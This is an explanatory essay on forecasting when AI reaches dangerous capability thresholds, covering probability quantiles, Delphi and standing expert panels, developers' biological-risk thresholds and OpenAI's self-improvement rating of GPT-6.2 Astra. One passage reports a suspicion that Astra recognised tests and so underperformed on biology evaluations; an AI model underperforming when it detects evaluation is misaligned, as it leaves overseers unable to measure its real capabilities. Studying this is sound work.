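# Forecasting when AI will reach dangerous capability thresholds: consensus dates, ranges and dissenting views

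## What it means to forecast the date of a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which, according to whoever sets it, a serious new danger begins or stronger safeguards become necessary. The threshold date is the date an AI system first reaches that level. Expert panels, survey teams and individual forecasters publish estimates of these dates for people who have to prepare, usually long before anyone can check whether the estimates were right.

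One much-discussed threshold is AI that could enable a novice to make a known pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties a release rule to this threshold. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI may not release a model rated High to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of such harm.

A developer bound by a rule like this wants to know the date in advance, because it can't release the model until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a post of June 2025, announced that the company expected its upcoming models to reach High and was already working on mitigations, but gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, specified only "some of the successors" of its o3 model, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher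 bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Even then, the company did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the model's safety document, acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices and described the decision to treat the model as High as a precaution.

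Regulators want the date for a different reason, which is to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A believable date would at least help a government judge how long it can safely wait.

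Biosecurity planners need to prepare early because some safeguards take a long time to put in place. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once language models had certain abilities. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back close to 0.3%, as *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports. A planner who accepts these estimates would want the screening law in force by the date models reach the threshold. The experts expected the abilities in 2030 at the earliest, but tests soon suggested that models already had some of them.

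### A probability spread over dates

Nobody knows the threshold date, so a forecast of it is a probability distribution over possible dates. If T is the threshold date, the cumulative probability F(t) is the probability that T is no later than t. F(t) starts near zero and never falls as t moves into the future. Most terms used in date forecasts are names for points on this curve.

The median date is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Other quantiles are defined the same way for other probabilities. The 10% quantile, for example, is an early date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened, and the 90% quantile is the corresponding late date. The 80% range runs from the first of these dates to the second, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

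Three hypothetical forecasters, Ana, Ben and Chen, are predicting when AI will reach the same threshold. They use the same resolution criteria (the written rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether and when the event has happened) and agree that no system has reached the threshold yet. Ana spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, Ben from the start of 2029 to the start of 2033, and Chen from the start of 2035 to the start of 2045. Within Ana's interval, her probability that the threshold has been reached by time t is F(t) = (t − 2027)/2, which equals 10% at 2027.2, or mid-March 2027.

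| Forecaster | Belief spread evenly over | 10% quantile | Median date | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2027 to 2029 | 2027.2 | 2028 | 2028.8 |
| Ben | 2029 to 2033 | 2029.4 | 2031 | 2032.6 |
| Chen | 2035 to 2045 | 2036 | 2040 | 2044 |

A year given alone means the start of that year. A real forecaster's probability doesn't drop to zero at the turn of a year, and real distributions are seldom this symmetrical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The second quarter of the probability covers two years and the third covers four. Date forecasts tend to stretch toward later dates like this because they can't extend earlier than the present but have no latest possible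 date.

A median date doesn't show how widely the probability is spread around it. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post, puts the median date for AI that can help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons at late 2025. That forecast gives even odds of an earlier or a later date, but the later half of the probability could fall mostly in 2026 or extend into the 2040s.

If a forecaster thinks the event might never happen, F(t) levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the probability of "never". For simplicity, Ana, Ben and Chen give "never" no probability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), shows how much this probability can matter. FRI asked when most members of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined there as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals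 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, *if* it did, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is around 2057, not 2050. This estimate is rough because the institute published the median of each answer separately, and those medians may come from different people. The forecast has no 90% date this century because the probability reaches only 80% by the century's end.

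In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and theorists for the years by which machines able to do most human jobs would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Respondents could also answer "never". Of 170 respondents, 2 did so for the 10% year, 7 for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Consistent answers should show this rise, because anyone who gives "never" a probability above 10% has no 90% year to report. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their published 90% year, 2075, reflects only the respondents who gave a year.

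### Median, most likely year, scenario, target

Readers often take a median for the forecaster's best guess at when the thing will happen. The best guess in that sense is the mode, the single most likely date, and with a lopsided spread the two come apart. Suppose somebody gives 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and scatters the remaining 48% over the decades after that. The most likely year is 2027. The median falls late in 2030. And the forecaster is 82% sure that the event will not happen in 2027. (Ana, Ben and Chen have medians but no most likely year, since each spreads belief evenly.)

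In April 2025, a small team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and then outstrips humans. Many readers took the title for a prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a member of the team, explained that the story's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. That median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still thought the story's year was the most likely one or close to it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the team later issued new figures, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with new numbers based on medians and reported a delay, part of which came only from comparing different statistics.

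Unlike both of these, a scenario is one path told in detail. Each detail is another chance to be wrong, so the whole story is less probable than any single event in it. Lifland says the team knowingly gave up likelihood in exchange for specific hypotheses that people could argue with. Scott Alexander, a co-author with a later median, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the vocabulary above, that is close to a 20% quantile, meaning there is about one chance in five that things go at least this fast.

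Targets are also confused with forecasts. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) found that their panel of space specialists agreed closely about the next fifteen years. The middle half of the panel's answers for a global satellite communication system ran from 1967 to 1970, while the automation panel's middle half for a direct link between brain and computer ran from 1985 to 2600. Gordon and Helmer attributed the narrow space ranges to a firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Such a range reflects confidence in a schedule, and is reliable only while the funding continues. Their composite picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon, which was not built. A developer's statement about when its own models will cross a threshold is probably also partly a target, since the developer decides what to train and when to release it.

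### From Delphi to standing panels

Gordon and Helmer were using a method called Delphi, which *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces to logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes its purpose as getting "the most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its features: experts answer anonymously, they see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, and a statistic represents the group's final answers.

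The 1964 study applied this to dates on a large scale. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, 82 of whom answered at least one questionnaire, and sent each of six panels four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart. For scientific breakthroughs, they asked each expert to spread probability over a series of time intervals, found the year when that expert's cumulative probability passed 50%, and then took the median and quartiles of those years across the panel. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988. These quartiles measure only the spread among the experts' medians and leave out each expert's own uncertainty.

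Answers could change a lot between rounds. The panel's median for widespread use of personality-changing drugs started at 2050, went to 2000 and finished at 1983. Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the wording between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, so it is hard to say how much of the movement came from persuasion and how much came from people interpreting the question the same way. The majority gave 2000 as the date for correcting hereditary defects by molecular engineering. Gordon and Helmer sent the panel the minority's argument for "later or never", which was that the work would require intervening in the embryo. The summary charts, however, showed medians and quartiles but not the arguments.

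One of their items, a machine that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test printed in English, already looks like an AI capability threshold with a specified test. Their sketch of the year 2000 includes high-IQ machines.

Delphi had critics inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional version unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted properly designed questionnaires instead. The AI forecasts of the following decades mostly came from questionnaires, though not always rigorous ones. The computer scientist Donald Michie had polled 67 colleagues on human-level machine intelligence in the early 1970s. Müller and Bostrom's survey, forty years later, was larger and asked for three points on each respondent's probability curve instead of one. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI followed in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts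 of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how that survey's analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three year-and-probability pairs and then merge the curves, making judgement calls at both steps.

A survey of this sort records opinion only once. Since June 2025 FRI has instead run a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions every month to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. FRI can also repeat a question to the same people and see whose answers have changed. For example, 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. No standing panel has a long record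 yet. In another RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. They advise planners to use AGI forecasts to lay out scenarios and to stop optimising around single dates.

Panels still publish single dates, and readers still ask for them. A consensus date is the one date a panel publishes after combining its members' forecasts. If Ana, Ben and Chen formed a panel, it could publish 2031, the middle of their three medians, as its consensus date. But Ana is certain that the threshold will be crossed at least two years before 2031, and Chen is certain that it will be crossed at least four years after. What may the panel publish as its date, its range and its dissent?

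## Defining a threshold so that its crossing can be recognised

Ana, Ben and Chen can form a panel only because they are all forecasting the date of the same event. If Ana were forecasting the date of a test score and Chen the date of a real attack, the twelve-year gap between their medians might not reflect any disagreement about AI. So the panel needs to settle its resolution criteria before it asks anyone for a date. Those criteria should let an outsider tell later whether the event has happened.

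Forecasters have mostly defined the crossing of a threshold in one of four ways: a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a declaration by the developer, an effect in the world, or a later vote by judges.

Benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison across developers and over time, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which found that they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions. It also scored 62.7% on the same benchmark, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate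 as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the higher score came from a custom set-up that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard set-up removes it after every move. If a forecast set the threshold at 90% on this benchmark without naming the set-up, it would be unclear whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed it.

A company's declaration that it has reached AGI is public and dated, but the company decides when to make it and what it means. It can also be unclear whether the company has made one. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials contained no such formal claim. A forecasting question about when OpenAI will declare AGI would need to specify who has to say it and where.

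Effects in the world are closest to what people worry about. One yearly measure of cybercrime is the losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In Wave 9 of its expert panel LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how these losses would grow. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If the threshold for dangerous AI hacking were set at $45 billion in yearly losses, the median expert would therefore expect it to be crossed by 2031 even with slow AI progress, and nobody could tell from the total how much of the loss AI had caused. Effects also tend to appear too late to serve as a warning.

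If no test captures a concept, such as AGI, judges can vote later on whether it has been reached, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' standards as well as the technology.

### How developers word their thresholds

Most large developers define biological danger by capability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares this approach with two alternatives. A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable probability and severity of harm, which are what matter but are very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds fall between the two in both ease of measurement and how well they track danger.

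The brief also collects the wording that its members used in May 2025. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Developer and level | Who gets the help | What it helps them do | Degree of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" | Tools available in 2021 |
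| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | "Significantly" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | Cause a mass casualty event | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "Material" | Other public research or tools |

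OpenAI and Anthropic each had a higher level too. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covers a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the general distinction is that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

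These wordings are similar enough that the Frontier Model Forum calls them an emerging consensus, but a forecaster can't resolve a question with any of them because none defines "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement, that one evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a threshold has been crossed, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

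Whether a threshold is crossed can depend on the baseline, shown in the last column of the table. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a laboratory procedure with the online resources of 2023, 12% can with today's free tools, and 15% can with a new model. The new model triples the 2023 success rate but raises today's by a quarter. If the free tools keep improving, a threshold with a moving baseline might never be crossed, even as novices become steadily more capable. A fixed baseline year avoids this, though the forum thinks it may become too rigid as other risks change.

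### Capability, release and harm have different dates

Outsiders usually learn of a threshold date only after it has passed, and how long after depends on the developer. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its upcoming Astra model was capable enough to need extra layers of safety (CNA, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*). It launched the model two days later. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A forecast of when the public can first use a capability therefore has to allow for a developer's decision to hold back a model.

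Small differences between events can also decide how a question resolves. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute's question about government restrictions counted only restrictions on a system's first public release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models were already out, though many people would call it a government restriction on an AI model.

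Harm may come much later than release, or never. The same survey asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the general public at 35%. *If* such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying by 0.62 gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so the date by which the experts think harm is as likely as not falls somewhere between 2035 and 2050. (As with the AGI figures, multiplying medians is only a rough method.)

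That date is of limited use to someone preparing for one particular capability. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An infrastructure failure could kill 50 people even if no AI system had crossed a biological threshold.

The survey also covered a much larger event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In the slow scenario, where AI is merely a capable assistant, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The 2050 and 2100 figures are five times as high in the first scenario, so these experts think capability matters a great deal to the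 risk, but they still consider such a catastrophe unlikely this century even if AI becomes extremely capable.

### The virology forecast that came true early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk used precise criteria, and its forecasts soon proved wrong. The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the probability that in 2028 humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved a specified result, and forecast when AI would achieve each result.

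In one scenario, an AI model outperformed the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in complex virology experiments and how to fix it. This was one of the results that raised the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and the estimate was 1.25%, or 0.4% with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening.

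Most of the experts expected the various capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030. Because the experts had tied so much risk to this result, the researchers then measured it. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, they compared the models with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the top team's level by April 2025.

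The forecasters' error may have come from expecting slower progress, overestimating how well the best human team would do, or not knowing how good the models already were.

The last of these probably explains much of the error. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. But o3 wasn't the first model to pass the average expert. eWeek reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored 33.6%. The institute had asked about a top team, not an average expert, so the event may well not have happened by then. If the scores are comparable, though, the remaining gap was at most about ten points. Anyone who knew about the 33.6% and still answered "after 2030" would have been expecting those ten points to take more than five years,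 when they took about six months.

The forecasters had little chance of knowing, because o3's score was already among the results when the test was published. The pace of progress still matters, since ten points in half a year is fast. There is less evidence on whether people overestimated the virologists. Models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, which suggests that the problem went beyond misjudging one team of people.

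Before asking for a date, a panel could separate these explanations by asking what the best model scores today and what the human team would score. It should also allow the answer "this has already happened". Ana, Ben and Chen agree that no system has reached their threshold yet, but the virology panel shows that a well-qualified group can be wrong about that.

### Does passing the test amount to the danger?

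Some people think it comes close. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the relevant skills, and none has been inclined to start a pandemic. If language models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the chance that one of them is so inclined rises by orders of magnitude. This argument holds only if people who get expert answers from a model also gain the skills, including the parts of laboratory work that are hard to put into words.

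Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had all the materials but minimal instructions. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in laboratories. In the group with the models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

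Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median prediction was 27% with the models and 12% without, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%.

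Forecasters expected the test result years later than it came, then overestimated how well the models would do in the laboratory. A panel can date a threshold too late under one definition and too early under another, even when both definitions are meant to capture the same danger.

The trial leaves open the possibility that models help. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four people in one and five in the other, which is too few to rule out even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind. When Parry and colleagues asked about repeats of the trial, the median forecast for novices with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. I would not be surprised if those numbers turned out too low, given how the virology forecast went.

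The respondents treated the trial as relevant to the real danger. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the 2028 outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than three laboratory skills.

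Experts' risk estimates also cast doubt on whether the virology score marks the start of the danger. In the 2025 study, the median expert said the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the test. o3 had done so by the time of the trial survey, yet the median respondent put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The two panels differed in makeup, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Still, if experts regarded the test as the threshold, their estimates should have been closer to 1.5%.

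SecureBio's own researchers also describe building evaluations that test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). These are slower and more expensive than a question set, so a panel that wants a quick answer will probably still use the question set. If it does, it should publish its date as the date when a model is expected to reach a given test score, and separately estimate how much that score changes the risk.

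### A declared threshold: GPT-6.2 Astra

A panel could avoid these problems by asking when a developer will declare that a threshold has been crossed. AI Digest, which runs public forecasting surveys about AI, has asked this about OpenAI's risk levels. OpenAI's latest declaration is a good test of the approach.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the safety document for two new models, Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026. According to the card, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra "meets the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement capabilities" and Sol does not. AI self-improvement means the ability to contribute to AI research. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI released to the public. In July, OpenAI had found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High in this category.

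Five kinds of test informed the rating. Astra had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine learning problems. The Random Archivist reports in *2027*, a personal blog, that Astra cut the small language model's training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. This large difference between two models released together makes their different ratings easier to understand. Zvi doubts that the tests are very informative by themselves but considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

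Other definitions give different dates for what sounds like the same event. In early September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The goal was a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The announcement came more than two months before the Astra rating. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher, has a target date of March 2028.

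Someone who prefers to measure the effect on research could conclude that AI has not yet crossed the important threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Humans remained central to the research.

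The rating depends on company policy. OpenAI chooses the tests and changes them. In December 2025, it assessed GPT-5.2 for self-improvement with four tests: OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Of these, it kept only MLE-Bench for GPT-6.2, in a revised version. A forecaster who had extrapolated the other three would have been tracking scores that the assessment no longer included. OpenAI also decides which models to release, so an internal model may have met the threshold before the "first externally released" one.

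The company also decides how much proof it needs, as its precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent showed. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity, but that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the thresholds. A forecasting question about declarations should state whether precautionary treatment counts. A model's behaviour can also complicate the evidence. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and suspects that this is why GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed on the biology evaluations. If he is right, a developer acting in good faith could still declare a crossing late.

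Ben spreads his probability for when the capability will arrive evenly from 2029 to 2033. Suppose the panel asks him instead when a developer will declare the threshold crossed, and he thinks the developer is equally likely to declare a year early, as a precaution, or a year late, after slow testing. Half of his probability now covers 2028 to 2032 and the other half covers 2030 to 2034. His median date is still 2031, but his 10% quantile moves from 2029.4 to 2028.8 and his 90% quantile from 2032.6 to 2033.2. His uncertainty about the developer therefore widens his 80% range from 3.2 years to 4.4.

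## Choosing a panel and drawing out its beliefs

Once a panel has settled its resolution criteria, it has to choose its members and word its questions. In surveys so far, changing the wording has sometimes moved the forecast date by decades, while changing the members has usually moved it by much less.

### Who can sit on a panel

AI researchers are the obvious people to ask because they know how the systems work and what their colleagues are about to try. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They may also know little about the non-technical factors that speed up or slow AI progress.

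Experts in the field where the harm would occur know what the harm requires. A virologist can point to the laboratory step that stops most novices, and an economist can judge how quickly firms will adopt a new tool. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* therefore describes a panel with more economists (69) than AI industry and policy experts (52). But knowing the field doesn't guarantee a good forecast, and virologists were the furthest off when they predicted how novices would do in Active Site's laboratory trial.

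Superforecasters are chosen for their forecasting record. Most of those on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were mostly geopolitical, so it is unclear how much of that skill carries over to predicting AI milestones decades away.

Superforecasters tend to be more sceptical of drastic change than specialists are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Estimates, presumably the superforecasters' since the experts were already at 20%, rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI beats human researchers on month-long projects.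 If so, the two groups may disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow.

Members of the public are useful mainly for comparison with experts. LEAP asked what AI would score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert predicted 75% and the median member of the public 50%. A government that plans to act on the experts' dates may want to know that most voters expect slower progress.

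A survey's results depend on who replies as well as who is invited. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, and 65% of attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence answered, compared with 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference group's median date for human-level AI was 2040, while the other three groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. Because the conference group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, the overall median was also 2040. A simple average of the four medians would have been 2047. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, and that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early.

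### How LEAP recruits and pays its experts

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to reduce this problem. The institute began with a sampling frame, a list of the people whose views the panel should represent. It chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The first version had 1,773 names, and the institute later added more than 2,000 to get enough replies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

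| Group | Where the institute looked for them | Experts taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, authors of top-rated conference papers | 76 |
| AI industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, an existing panel of US economists, conference attendees | 68 |
| AI policy | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 119 |

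Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys.

The mix of experts who replied differed from the mix on the full list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents.

The institute corrects for this by weighting some answers more heavily. If effective altruism were the only imbalance, each respondent with ties to it would count as half a person (14/28) and everyone else as about 1.2 (86/72). Correcting for another characteristic slightly undoes the first correction, so the institute cycles through all of them until the weighted panel resembles the list. Weighting reduced effective altruists' share of the panel to 12% and raised laboratory employees' share to 16%, but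 it hardly changed the main results.

That is reassuring about the characteristics the institute measured, but it can't show whether the laboratory employees who were too busy to answer expect faster progress than those who answered. If they do, giving double weight to the employees who answered won't correct the resulting bias.

LEAP's four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. So adding another twenty economists would probably not change the panel's dates much.

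Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background data and resolution criteria. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, or about eight minutes a question, including writing a rationale (a short explanation of the forecast). The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83.

Those fees don't depend on how accurate the forecasts are. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, formulas under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. The prizes give people a reason to be careful about questions that will resolve in a year or two, but a prize that depends on what happens by 2040 is probably a much weaker incentive.

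The institute also gives prizes for the best rationales, and keeps the judging criteria secret so that nobody can tailor their rationales to them. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of rationales. Rationales show why people disagree, and can also show that someone has answered a different question from the one asked. This can happen even when questions are carefully worded, and the institute had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because too many people had misunderstood it.

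Readers can misunderstand a question too. For one item, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panellists to predict which description the panel would choose in 2030. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves, including 23% for rapid progress. But a forecaster could be confident that rapid progress is coming and still doubt that other people will call it rapid. The institute corrected the description after a commenter objected.

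### Drawing out one person's dates

Few people have a complete probability curve in mind when they join a panel. An interviewer can build one from a handful of answers. With Ben, whose probability runs evenly from 2029 to 2033, the interview might go like this:

1. The interviewer goes through the resolution criteria with Ben, then asks whether the event may already have happened and how likely it is never to happen. Ben rules out both.
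2. She asks for the earliest and latest dates he finds plausible, and he gives 2029 and 2033. She leaves his best guess until later because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.
3. She asks for the date at which he would be equally happy to bet on "before" or "after". He chooses 2031, which is his median.
4. She asks him to suppose that the threshold will be crossed before 2031, and to split that period into two equally likely parts. He splits it at 2030. He splits the later period at 2032.
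5. She checks the answers with a bet. Ben's dates imply a 25% chance by the start of 2030, the same as the chance of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. If he would rather bet on the heart, then 25% is too high and his 2030 date should move later.
6. She draws a curve through his answers and shows him something he hasn't said, such as a 10% chance by 2029.4. He can then correct it.

Interviewing thousands of people this way is impractical. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues instead wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues, and asked each for three pairs of a year and a probability. They received 2,778 responses.

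AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* how it tried to get a fair sample. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to accept, and AI Impacts paid respondents. It also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. About 15% of those invited took part. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

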